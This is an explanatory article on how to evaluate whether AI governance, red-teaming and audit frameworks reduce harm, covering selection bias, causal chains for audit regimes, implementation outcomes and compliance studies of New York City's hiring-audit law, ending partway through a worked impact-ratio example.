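# How to tell whether an AI governance or audit framework works

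## What it means for a governance framework to work

An AI governance framework is a set of rules, roles and procedures intended to change how an organisation builds or uses artificial intelligence. Companies write some frameworks for themselves, and legislatures and regulators impose others. They are usually meant to make harm less likely, for example by reducing the number of job applicants whom software wrongly rejects or the number of models on the market that could help someone build a weapon. Whether a framework achieves that is an empirical question, and researchers in medicine, education and public policy have spent decades working out how to answer such questions. Programme evaluation is the study of whether an intervention produces its intended result, and implementation science, a related field, is the study of how people put interventions into practice. So far researchers have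 applied little of either to AI governance.

### Three kinds of intervention

A risk management framework is a documented procedure for identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks. Some are general, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which any organisation may adopt. Developers of the most capable models also write their own, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out what the developer will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, summarises the second version of one of these, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI must have safeguards and security controls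 in place for a model in the "High" tier, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model reaches the "Critical" tier, meaning it could open up new routes to such harm, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for ways to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix them. Many companies do this voluntarily, but some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a risk of large-scale harm to carry out and document adversarial testing.

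An audit is a formal check against stated criteria. In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff check controls that they do not run themselves. In an external, or third-party, audit, an outside body checks them. An audit regime is the wider arrangement that determines who must undergo an audit, who may conduct one, and what happens to the findings. New York City's Local Law 144 created an audit regime for hiring. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.

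These categories overlap. A frontier safety framework often prescribes red-teaming, and an auditor may check whether it took place. Anyone testing a framework therefore has to say whether they are testing all of it or one component.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says a framework works may mean that it exists, that people follow it, that it changes decisions, or that it reduces harm. Each claim needs its own evidence.

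It is easy to show that governance frameworks and tools exist. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 entries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as of July 2025, including 24 certification schemes or quality marks. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Outside groups have graded the companies' frameworks, but those grades are evidence about the documents rather than their effects.

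Much less is known about fidelity, the degree to which organisations do what the documents prescribe. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), an analysis of 480 publicly visible AI incidents, begins by noting that it is also unclear whether duties that apply after a system's release take effect at all when the system causes harm.

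An organisation can also follow a procedure fully and still release the same product on the same day as it would have without it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) calls this "symbolic compliance". A firm adopts committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator, without changing its practices or the resulting risks. The idea comes from legal scholarship, notably Lauren Edelman's work on the personnel procedures that American employers created in response to anti-discrimination law. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening in AI, and many practitioners in the studies they reviewed feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

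In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their danger thresholds, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is some evidence that frameworks change decisions, although a company worried enough about weapons to write down such a threshold might have added the safeguards without a framework. Even if the framework did change the decision, it may not have reduced harm, because the safeguards might fail or the person they stopped might turn to another company's model.

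### Testing a system and testing the rule that governs it

Most testing in AI is testing of AI systems. Developers run models against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and red teams attack the models. The randomised trials that the field has begun to run mostly test AI systems too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines its subject as trials that measure how access to AI, or use of it, causally affects some outcome. Researchers assign some people to work with an AI system and others to work without one, so the intervention is the AI. In a trial of a governance framework, the intervention would be the rule, and the participants would be the teams or firms subject to it.

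Testing a model and testing the framework that governs it can lead to opposite conclusions. If a red team finds forty flaws in a model, that is bad news about the model as it stood, but it may be good news about the red-teaming requirement if the developer fixes the flaws and would otherwise have missed them. A model's passing every safety test is not evidence that the developer's risk management framework works if the developer would have built the same model without it.

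The effect of a framework can also be confused with "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which compares the world with the model to a world without it, whereas testing the framework requires comparing the company to the same company without the framework.

### The effect, and why the obvious comparison misses it

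Statisticians make this second comparison precise using potential outcomes. Y₁ is the number of harmful incidents a firm would have in a given year with the framework, and Y₀ is the number it would have in the same year without it. The effect of the framework on that firm is Y₁ − Y₀, and a negative value means that the framework prevented incidents. The firm either has the framework that year or does not, so nobody can observe both numbers, and the missing one is called the counterfactual.

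What people can observe is a set of firms that adopted the framework (write D = 1 for these) and a set that did not (D = 0). The tempting move is to subtract one group's average from the other's. With E standing for the average, and the vertical bar for "among firms where", the raw gap is

E(Y₁ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 0).

The two terms describe different firms. To see what follows from that, subtract and then add back the number of incidents that adopters would have had without the framework, E(Y₀ | D = 1). The total stays the same, but it now falls into two parts:

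effect on adopters = E(Y₁ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 1)

selection bias = E(Y₀ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 0)

Selection bias is the difference in outcomes between adopters and non-adopters that would have existed even if no firm had adopted the framework. Suppose adopters average 2 incidents a year and non-adopters average 5. The gap is 3 incidents, and it would be true to say that adopters have 60% fewer. But if the adopters were already careful firms that would have averaged 2.5 incidents without the framework, its effect is a reduction of half an incident a year, or 20%. The other 2.5 incidents, five-sixths of the gap, are selection bias.

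The bias can also run the other way. Firms may adopt a framework because they have just had a scandal, or because their products are unusually dangerous. If such firms would have had 6 incidents without the framework and have 5.5 with it, the framework again prevents half an incident. But they still look worse than non-adopters with 5, and a critic could conclude that the framework does harm. More data of the same kind would not correct either bias, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The remedy is a comparison group whose average number of incidents is a credible estimate of E(Y₀ | D = 1), and most programme evaluation methods are ways of finding or creating one.

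Two qualifications matter for AI in particular. The half incident is the effect on firms that chose to adopt the framework. A government considering a mandate needs to know the effect on firms that did not, which may be larger, because they have more incidents to prevent, or smaller, because they will comply grudgingly. The notation also treats "the framework" as one definite thing, but frontier safety frameworks differ a good deal. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest tier, Amazon commits to not deploying a model publicly without appropriate mitigations, and xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. An average effect of "having a frontier safety framework" would combine the effects of these different frameworks and might not match the effect of any of them.

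### With the framework, compared with what?

Y₀ stands for outcomes "without the framework", which does not specify what the firm would do instead. It might follow no rule, a voluntary practice of its own, or a rival rule.

The measured effect of a governance framework depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a law requires AI developers to write and follow a safety framework. A developer would have 5 incidents a year with no framework, 4 under its existing voluntary framework, 3.8 under the law, and 3.5 under a competing bill that adds an external audit. The law therefore prevents 1.2 incidents a year compared with no framework and 0.2 compared with the voluntary one, but results in 0.3 more than the competing bill would. The first figure matters to someone asking whether safety frameworks are worth having at all, the second to a legislator deciding whether to make an existing practice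 compulsory, and the third to a legislator choosing between the two bills. Advocates will tend to quote the first, but it is often the least relevant for frontier developers, since many had published frameworks before any law required them to.

Voluntary practice is an unreliable baseline for measuring a law's effect. Deng and colleagues report that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write internal policies, create specialist roles and set aside money well before enforcement begins. If so, what firms do "voluntarily" in the year before a law takes effect is already partly a response to the law, and a comparison with that year will underestimate the law's effect.

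### Where the evidence stands

Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". They attribute this mainly to a shortage of incident reporting and monitoring, which makes it hard to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently developers apply them. Frontier safety frameworks are mostly recent, public information about them is scarce, and there are no standardised external audits of them. They also judge that it is too early to assess how newer laws affect practices or risk. These laws include the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their review covers evidence published before December 2025.

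Organisations use smaller tools to put their frameworks into practice, such as checklists, documentation templates and software for measuring bias. Evidence that these tools work is limited, largely because few people have looked for it. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 such tools. It separated usability, or how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, or how far one can establish a causal link between using the tool and the desired outcome in a given setting. Most of the evaluations concerned usability. Only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness, and their evidence was thin. One reported a classroom trial of a workshop guide, and another reported a series of pilot workshops.

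The typical study observed one person using one tool, often with a widely used public dataset. This can show whether a data scientist understands a fairness chart, but not whether her manager will delay a launch because of it. Berman and colleagues also point out that a tool's ease of use may conflict with its effectiveness, because many of these tools are meant to interrupt developers' normal work, while evaluators tended to favor tools that fitted smoothly into it. They searched in late 2022 and chose their sample for variety, not to represent the field statistically, so their counts are better evidence of common evaluation habits than of exact proportions.

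Later, larger reviews have found much the same. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools and found some form of validation for 82 (36%). They counted even a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code as validation, so fewer tools must have evidence of an effect on real development work, and fewer still evidence of less harm. Developers who do test a framework's effectiveness may define it as something less than reducing harm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports a pilot of an external assurance framework on two real AI systems, which is more than most developers have done. It defines effectiveness as the framework's ability to diagnose problems, suggest suitable solutions and improve the practices around a system.

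*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found 19 governance frameworks for health care, only six of which came out of primary research. On a seven-point scale, 14 scored three or lower for the methods behind them, and 17 scored three or lower for the information they gave on how to implement them. These scores rate how each framework was developed and described. A badly documented framework could still protect patients, but a hospital choosing among the 19 would have little information on which to base its choice.

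In the broadest count, Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments. Most of the studies dealt with older predictive systems, and the reviewers doubt whether the findings apply to generative AI. They excluded research that did not involve practitioners directly, so an economist's analysis of incident records before and after a new law would not have been counted. Even so, two experiments are a very small base of evidence. The reviewers advise the field to stop cataloguing the same obstacles and start testing interventions inside working organisations.

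## The steps between a written rule and a harm avoided

Testing a governance framework starts with a written account of the steps by which it is supposed to reduce harm, which evaluators call a programme theory. They usually draw it as a logic model, a diagram that runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. For an audit regime, the inputs are the law, the auditors, their fees and their access to the system. The activities are their tests and interviews, and the output is a report. The outcomes come later, when a developer changes its product and fewer people are harmed. Under the UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluating British policy, evaluators also write down the assumptions that connect each step to the next, and how good the evidence is for each assumption.

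A diagram of a programme's steps can still leave out why the programme works. In *The Essence of Program Theory*, Funnell and Rogers (2011) imagine a programme that gives each participant seven apples a week to improve their health. The apples might work by raising vitamin C levels, by supplying quercetin (a chemical in the skin), or by replacing doughnuts and potato chips. All three explanations start with apples and end with better health, but an evaluator would have to measure different things to check each one. The best substitute where apples are scarce also depends on the explanation, since other fruit would supply vitamin C but red onions would supply quercetin.

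### The chain for an audit regime

Suppose a flaw in an AI system is going to hurt someone. Five things have to happen for an audit regime to prevent the harm by finding the flaw.

The regime has to cover the system. If the law exempts small firms, or tools that a company uses only internally, the remaining steps don't apply to those systems.

Someone then has to do the audit properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a favourable auditor. They would also observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and the industry.

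A properly conducted audit may still miss the flaw. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), an auditor who can inspect a model's internal calculations should outperform one who sees only its inputs and outputs, and more data and computing power allow more extensive tests and firmer findings.

If the auditor finds the flaw, someone with authority over the product has to respond. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that an audit only produces information, which other people must understand and use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) collects cases in which companies and public bodies acted on audit findings, but an audit does not itself force them to. Finally, the fix has to work. A developer might retrain a hiring model to remove a bias against women but leave a bias against older women.

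A red-teaming requirement depends on a similar chain, but different steps are difficult. A red team has to think of attacks that nobody has listed, so more depends on its skill and the time it has. The fix is also harder, because it has to stop variants of an attack as well as the version the red team tried. A filter that blocks one wording of a dangerous request but lets a paraphrase through prevents little harm.

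In a risk management framework, the firm's own staff have to foresee the risk, estimate its size, notice when a model reaches the level of danger named in the document, and apply the prescribed safeguard. If nobody foresees a risk at the start, none of the later steps happen for that risk. The staff who measure the risk also work for the managers who would be hurt by a delay, so the people who report a finding are less independent of the people who respond to it than in an external audit.

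### The chain as a product

Take a harm that would occur if there were no audit regime. Let C mean that the regime covers the system, A that someone audits it properly, F that the auditor finds the flaw, R that someone with authority responds, and W that the fix works. The probability that the regime averts the harm is

P(C) × P(A | C) × P(F | C, A) × P(R | C, A, F) × P(W | C, A, F, R).

The fourth term, for example, is the probability of a response when a proper audit of a covered system has found the flaw. The table applies invented values to 1,000 such harms. Its last column gives the share of those harms that the regime would avert if that one step never failed and the others stayed the same.

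| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Harms left in the chain, of 1,000 | Share averted if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is covered | 0.6 | 600 | 11.2% |
| Audit is done properly | 0.7 | 420 | 9.6% |
| Flaw is found | 0.5 | 210 | 13.4% |
| Someone responds | 0.4 | 84 | 16.8% |
| Fix works | 0.8 | 67 | 8.4% |

The regime averts only 6.7% of the harms, even though none of these values looks disastrous on its own. Doubling the probability of a response, from 0.4 to 0.8, doubles the share averted to 13.4%. More harms escape through gaps in coverage than at any other step (400 of the 1,000), but extending the law to every system would raise the share averted only to 11.2%, because the newly covered systems would go through the same weak steps as the rest.

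### What the product assumes

The formula holds if each term describes only the harms that survived the earlier steps. In practice, evaluators will take the terms from different sources, and the product can then be badly wrong. Suppose that careful and careless firms each account for half of the harms. Careful firms get a proper audit 90% of the time and respond to 70% of findings, while for careless firms the figures are 50% and 10%. The averages are 0.7 and 0.4, as in the table, and their product is 0.28. But the true probability of both a proper audit and a response is 0.63 in careful firms and 0.05 in careless ones, which averages 0.34. With the other terms unchanged, the regime averts 8.2% of harms instead of 6.7%. If careless firms caused most of the harm, the same product would be too high instead of too low.

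The terms also have to count harms, since a law that covers 60% of systems may cover 90% of the harm if it picks out the dangerous ones. And they have to leave out flaws that the firm would have found and fixed anyway. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers AI auditors that share components, such as the same underlying model, with the system they check, and so may share its blind spots. If a firm misses a flaw with probability p and the auditor misses it with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between the two misses, the probability that both miss it is

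pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose a firm and its auditor each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 9% of flaws, and the auditor catches 70% of what the firm missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5% of flaws, and the auditor catches only 35% of what the firm missed. The auditor catches 70% of all flaws in both cases, so a test of the auditor alone would not reveal the difference.

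The formula also assumes that changing one step doesn't affect the others. The threat of heavy fines might double the response rate but make firms less open with auditors. If the probability of finding a flaw then fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the regime would avert 8.1% of harms instead of 13.4%. On the other hand, the formula gives each flaw only one chance to be caught. An auditor who returns every year may find a flaw she missed earlier, and a partial fix may prevent some harm.

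Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky did similar arithmetic in their book *Implementation*, multiplying the probabilities of the many approvals that a US federal programme needs. The result was so low that it seemed puzzling that any programme succeeded. Alexander (1989) objected in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depended on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how implementation happens. The same objections apply to using the audit chain to forecast how much harm a law will prevent. The chain is more useful for deciding what to measure, and for asking a law's supporters which step they expect it to strengthen.

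### Effects that the chain leaves out

The product includes only harms averted because an auditor found something. It omits one of the main reasons to have audits, which is that firms may improve their systems because they expect a check. *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a retrospective on the use of programme theory, describes Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley's example of car park cameras, which might reduce theft by helping to catch thieves or by deterring them. If the cameras deter thieves, a successful scheme could produce hardly any arrests.

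Audits that find nothing are just as ambiguous, because the firms may have cleaned up beforehand or the auditors may be poor. Deterrence could also be large compared with detection. Suppose the prospect of an audit leads covered firms to prevent a tenth of their harms. The law covers 60% of all harms, so deterrence prevents 6% of the total. Audits then avert about another 6% from what remains, so the regime's total effect is about 12%, half of it from audit findings.

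Firms may also respond in ways that work against the regime, by shifting risky work to products the law does not cover or by reducing the harms an auditor measures while letting others grow. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this displacement could happen. In the model, the audit and the affected community each assign their own weights to four kinds of harm. When the two sets of weights are proportional, reducing harm as the audit scores it also reduces what the community suffers. As the weights diverge, more of the harm can move outside what the audit measures. The model shows that badly chosen measures can lead to displacement without any malice, but it cannot show how often real firms do this. To find out, an evaluator would have to collect data on exempt systems and unmeasured harms as well as on the audited ones.

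An audit can also make people trust a system they should not. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA, warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a defective system. It cites research suggesting that audits can satisfy New York's hiring law while assessing bias incompletely. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum review of AI governance tools, likewise concluded that untested tools could create "a false sense of confidence". If a hospital stops double-checking a diagnostic system because it has passed an audit, patients may be worse off than if nobody had audited it. A regime can therefore have a negative effect, even though the product in the previous section cannot go below zero.

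A framework can cause two further problems inside the firm. Engineers who spend a week filling in templates have less time for safety tests, and if the tests would have caught more than the templates do, the framework has increased risk. Staff may also become reluctant to write risks down, for fear that a regulator or a court will later read the document as an admission. The firm's risk register would then get shorter while its products stayed as dangerous as before, and an evaluator who measured safety by the number of recorded risks would count this as progress. An evaluator can check for the first problem by using records of how engineers divide their time before and after the rule, and for the second by comparing the register with what staff say in confidential interviews.

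The *Magenta Book* recommends writing a "negative programme theory", an account of why the causal steps might not happen and the desired outcome might not follow. For an audit regime, this account should also cover displacement, false assurance and costs inside the firm, so that evaluators collect data on them before the law takes effect.

### A wrong theory or a sound one badly carried out

When harm does not fall, the people responsible need to know whether to enforce the framework better or replace it. Funnell and Rogers distinguish implementation failure, where people did not carry out the intervention properly, from theory failure, where they did and it still did not work. They show how data on the intermediate steps can tell the two apart. In the apple programme, an evaluator records whether staff delivered the apples, participants ate them, their vitamin C levels rose and their health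 improved. The table below adapts that scheme to an audit regime. "Harm falls" means a fall relative to a credible comparison group.

| Audits done as designed | Firms act on findings | Retests show flaws gone | Harm falls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Implementation failure |
| Yes | No | No | No | Firms do not respond |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Theory failure: the fixes do not work |
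| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure: the flaws were not causing much of the harm, or it moved elsewhere |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with the theory |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Theory failure: harm fell for some other reason, such as deterrence |

A study that recorded only incidents would show the same disappointing result in each of the first four cases and a success in the last. A government that then copied that last regime might copy the wrong part.

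When firms don't respond to an audit, whether the implementation or the theory failed depends on what the rule requires. If the law orders firms to fix what auditors find and they ignore it, they have not implemented the law. If it orders only an audit and a published report, on the assumption that embarrassment will make firms fix the problems, then the firms have complied in full and the assumption was wrong. Stricter enforcement would help only in the first case. An intervention can also have the expected effect, but too weakly to matter. In Funnell and Rogers' example, vitamin C might rise, but by too little to affect health. A two-day audit may likewise lead to real but trivial repairs, which would be a reason to try a longer audit before giving up on the idea.

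Filling in such a table requires records from every step: which systems the law covers, what the auditors did, what they found, what the firm changed, and how the system performed on a retest. Much of this cannot be recovered afterwards. Srivastava and Sah (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that organisations often deploy AI systems without logging the data needed to work out later what difference the systems made. A regulator who waits until a law's five-year review to ask what firms did about audit findings will probably face the same problem.

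### Checking that a rule is specific enough to test

An evaluability assessment, which checks whether a full evaluation could succeed, is worth doing before paying for the evaluation itself. Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute developed the method in the 1970s, after finding that evaluators often judged US federal programmes against goals that were unrealistic or that decision-makers disagreed on. *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices* (Leviton, Khan and colleagues, 2010) describes how a small team reads the programme's documents, interviews the people involved, drafts a logic model and revises it in response to their comments. The team then observes the programme in action and judges whether it could plausibly reach its goals with the time and resources it has.

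Leviton and colleagues describe a programme that taught young children how their organs work, on the assumption that they would then lead healthier lives. Its manager saw it as health education, the teachers as help with the science curriculum, and the funder as good publicity. The assessors concluded that its exhibits were unlikely to change anyone's lifestyle, so a costly study of the children's health would have been a waste.

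A New York City rule on obesity prevention in day care centres limited fruit juice to six ounces a day and television to 60 minutes, and required at least 60 minutes of physical activity for children aged one and over. City inspectors enforced it. An evaluator could tell whether a centre was complying, and compliance would plausibly affect what children ate and how much they moved.

In *Planning Evaluability Assessments*, a review for Britain's Department for International Development, Davies (2013) turned the guidance of eight international agencies into a checklist. It covers the project's design, the data available, and the institutional setting, including whether anyone wants the results. The design questions include whether the goals are clear, whether an unbroken causal chain leads to them, and whether different observers using the same indicator would reach the same answer. The assessments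 that the department commissioned as desk studies cost £4,000 on average. Davies found little systematic evidence that evaluability assessments improve the evaluations that follow, but at that price even a small improvement would make them worthwhile.

An invented but familiar-sounding clause about responding to an audit might read: "The developer shall take appropriate and timely steps to address significant risks identified by the auditor." *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a more specific procedure for auditing contributions to AI research. It assigns each finding that requires a repair to a named executive and sets a deadline. Restrictions on the contribution stay in place until someone has verified the repair, unless an appeal changes them.

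The vague clause fails on reliability because evaluators can interpret it differently. Suppose a developer answers every finding within three months, usually with a memo and occasionally with a change to the product. One evaluator might accept the memos as "appropriate steps" and put the response rate at 80%, while another counts only the product changes and puts it at 20%. With the other values from the worked example, the regime averts 13.4% of harms on the first reading and 3.4% on the second, and the clause gives no basis for choosing between them. It also doesn't specify who must act, so an evaluator would not know whose records to ask for.

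Under the precise clause, two evaluators with the same records should agree on how many repairs passed verification by the deadline and which executives missed it. They would still need to settle how the verifier tests a repair and find incident data for the last step of the chain. A precise clause can also be a bad one. Davies notes that a theory can be clear and plausible enough to evaluate and still be wrong. Executives facing a deadline may choose whichever patch will pass verification soonest, and the records would then show every repair completed on time while the same people continued to get hurt.

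## Measuring whether a framework was carried out

Records of what firms did about a rule matter even when harm has fallen. Suppose a red-teaming requirement prevents 20% of incidents in firms that carry it out and none in the rest. If all firms start with the same number of incidents and a quarter of them carry out the requirement, total incidents fall by 5%. The total would also fall by 5% if every firm carried out the requirement and it prevented only 5% of incidents. The government should enforce the rule in the first case and redesign it in the second, and it needs the records to tell the two cases apart.

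Implementation scientists therefore take separate measurements of how people carry out an intervention and what it achieves. *Implementation capital*, a paper on how social ties help practitioners use proven methods, distinguishes implementation outcomes from service outcomes, such as efficiency, and clinical outcomes, such as wellbeing. For a law on hiring software, an implementation outcome might be the share of employers that commissioned an audit, while the final outcome would be the number of applicants rejected because of their race or sex. *Challenges and Mitigation Strategies in the Development and Feasibility Assessment*, a study of a digital treatment for depression, treats implementation outcomes as intermediate, because a badly implemented treatment will probably not help patients.

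### Proctor's eight outcomes

In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed eight implementation outcomes. The definitions below follow *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, a review of later work. The indicators are examples of what an evaluator could measure for an AI governance framework.

| Outcome | Meaning | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | The people involved find the intervention agreeable | Share of engineers who call the pre-release risk review worthwhile in an anonymous survey |
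| Adoption | An organisation decides or begins to use it | Share of covered firms that have hired an auditor |
| Appropriateness | It seems to fit the setting and the problem | Product teams' ratings of how well the required tests match their product's risks |
| Feasibility | People can use it successfully in that setting | Share of audits in which the auditor obtained the necessary data and access |
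| Fidelity | People carry it out as its designers prescribed | Share of required red-team tests that the team ran on the version released |
| Cost | The financial burden of putting it into practice | Fees and staff time per system reviewed |
| Penetration | Number who receive it, divided by number eligible | Systems with a completed review, divided by all covered systems in use |
| Sustainability | The organisation keeps it going | Share of firms still completing reviews on schedule after three years |

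An evaluator can survey staff about acceptability and appropriateness within weeks, long before any incident data exist, and poor scores are an early sign of trouble. High scores are harder to interpret, because staff may like a review that never stops them from doing anything. Berman and colleagues found that usability tests are common among evaluations of responsible AI tools. These tests mostly concern acceptability and feasibility, so they can miss whether a team that finds a checklist easy to use still skips half of it.

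Recording fidelity takes more than a yes or no. Evaluators usually ask which parts of the prescribed content people delivered, how much of each, how well, and how the recipients responded. Suppose a rule requires outside experts to spend 200 hours red-teaming the version of a model that the developer will release. One developer spends 200 hours on an early version and then retrains the model. Another spends 60 hours on the final version. Both can truthfully report that they did red-teaming, but the first tested a version it won't release, and the second did less than a third of the required hours.

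The evaluator also has to decide in advance which parts of a rule are essential, because organisations adapt rules to their circumstances. A ten-person start-up might give one engineer the duties of a risk committee. If the committee is meant to let someone outside the product team stop a release, the start-up has followed the rule in substance only if the engineer works outside that team and can stop a release.

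Penetration is often hard to measure because a firm may not have a complete list of the AI systems it uses. The list is especially likely to miss AI features inside software that the firm bought for some other purpose. A firm that has reviewed 30 of the 40 systems on its list will report penetration of 75%, but if it actually uses 120 systems, the true figure is 25%.

### RE-AIM, CFIR and hybrid designs

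RE-AIM, which Russell Glasgow and colleagues published in 1999, measures some of the same things but also includes the intervention's effect. The letters stand for reach (the share of intended beneficiaries who receive the programme), effectiveness, adoption (the share of organisations that take it up), implementation (how consistently they deliver it, and at what cost) and maintenance. For reach and adoption, evaluators also compare participants with non-participants.

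Reach and adoption can differ widely when firms vary in size. Suppose 5 of 100 employers audit their hiring software, and those five receive 60% of all job applications. Adoption is 5%, but reach is 60%. If the five were already the most careful employers, the audits cover the applicants who needed them least.

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is a guide to why implementation went well or badly. Laura Damschroder and colleagues assembled it from earlier theories in 2009 and updated it in 2022. It sorts possible causes into five domains: the intervention, the outer setting (such as laws and markets), the inner setting (the organisation's structure, culture and resources), the individuals involved, and the process of putting the intervention into practice. If product teams keep skipping a risk review, the cause might be a confusing template, a rival's imminent launch,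 a shortage of reviewers, a manager who thinks the review is pointless, or an announcement that half the staff never saw. An evaluator who asks about all five domains is less likely to recommend more training when the problem is a shortage of reviewers.

Researchers have traditionally established that an intervention works before studying how to get people to use it, a sequence that can take many years. In 2012 Geoffrey Curran and colleagues described three "hybrid" designs that study both together. A type 1 design mainly tests the intervention's effect but also collects information on its implementation. For an audit law, evaluators might compare hiring outcomes at employers with and without audits, and record what each auditor did. A type 2 design gives the two questions equal weight, so evaluators might also test whether employers comply better when they must file audits in a public register.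 A type 3 design mainly tests ways to secure compliance. Evaluators might compare routine inspections with waiting for complaints, while also tracking hiring outcomes.

Type 3 makes most sense when there is already good reason to think the intervention works. There is no such reason for most AI governance frameworks, so a type 3 study could identify the easiest way to get firms to adopt a framework that doesn't work. Types 1 and 2 suit the current evidence better.

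### Who complies with New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, illustrates these measurements in practice. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, employers must commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary of it on their website, and notify candidates that they use an automated tool. The same duties apply to tools for deciding promotions. Fines run to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not forbid employers from using a tool that turns out to be biased. It relies on publicity, the threat of action under federal discrimination law, and job seekers' freedom to apply elsewhere to push employers towards fairer software.

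Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for them, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices, and 11 had posted both. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates and included some whose audits the researchers had already found, so the 5% is not an estimate for employers across New York City.

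The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore have to audit software that another can use without an audit, and employers judge for themselves whether they meet the test. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be withholding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which of these employers are exempt and which are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

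Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 267, to 100%, if it covered only those 14. If it covered a tenth of the 267, about 27, the rate would be 52%. These rates are correct only if the team missed no audits and no exempt employer posted one voluntarily.

Asking the employers did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

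### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined fidelity by reading every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet it.

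Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, just above the threshold.

Now suppose that another 20 people applied without stating their sex. The audit leaves them out of the calculation, but they could change the answer. Gerchick and colleagues work out how far by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group and assuming first that the tool rejected them all, then that it selected them all. If s is the number selected from a group, n the number of known applicants in it, and x the number of unknown applicants, then

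s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

This gives the women a rate between 42/120 = 0.35 and 62/120 = 0.52. If the men's rate stays at 0.50, the impact ratio is between 0.70 and 1.03. The published figure of 0.84 is therefore compatible with both a clear breach of the four-fifths rule and no disadvantage to women.

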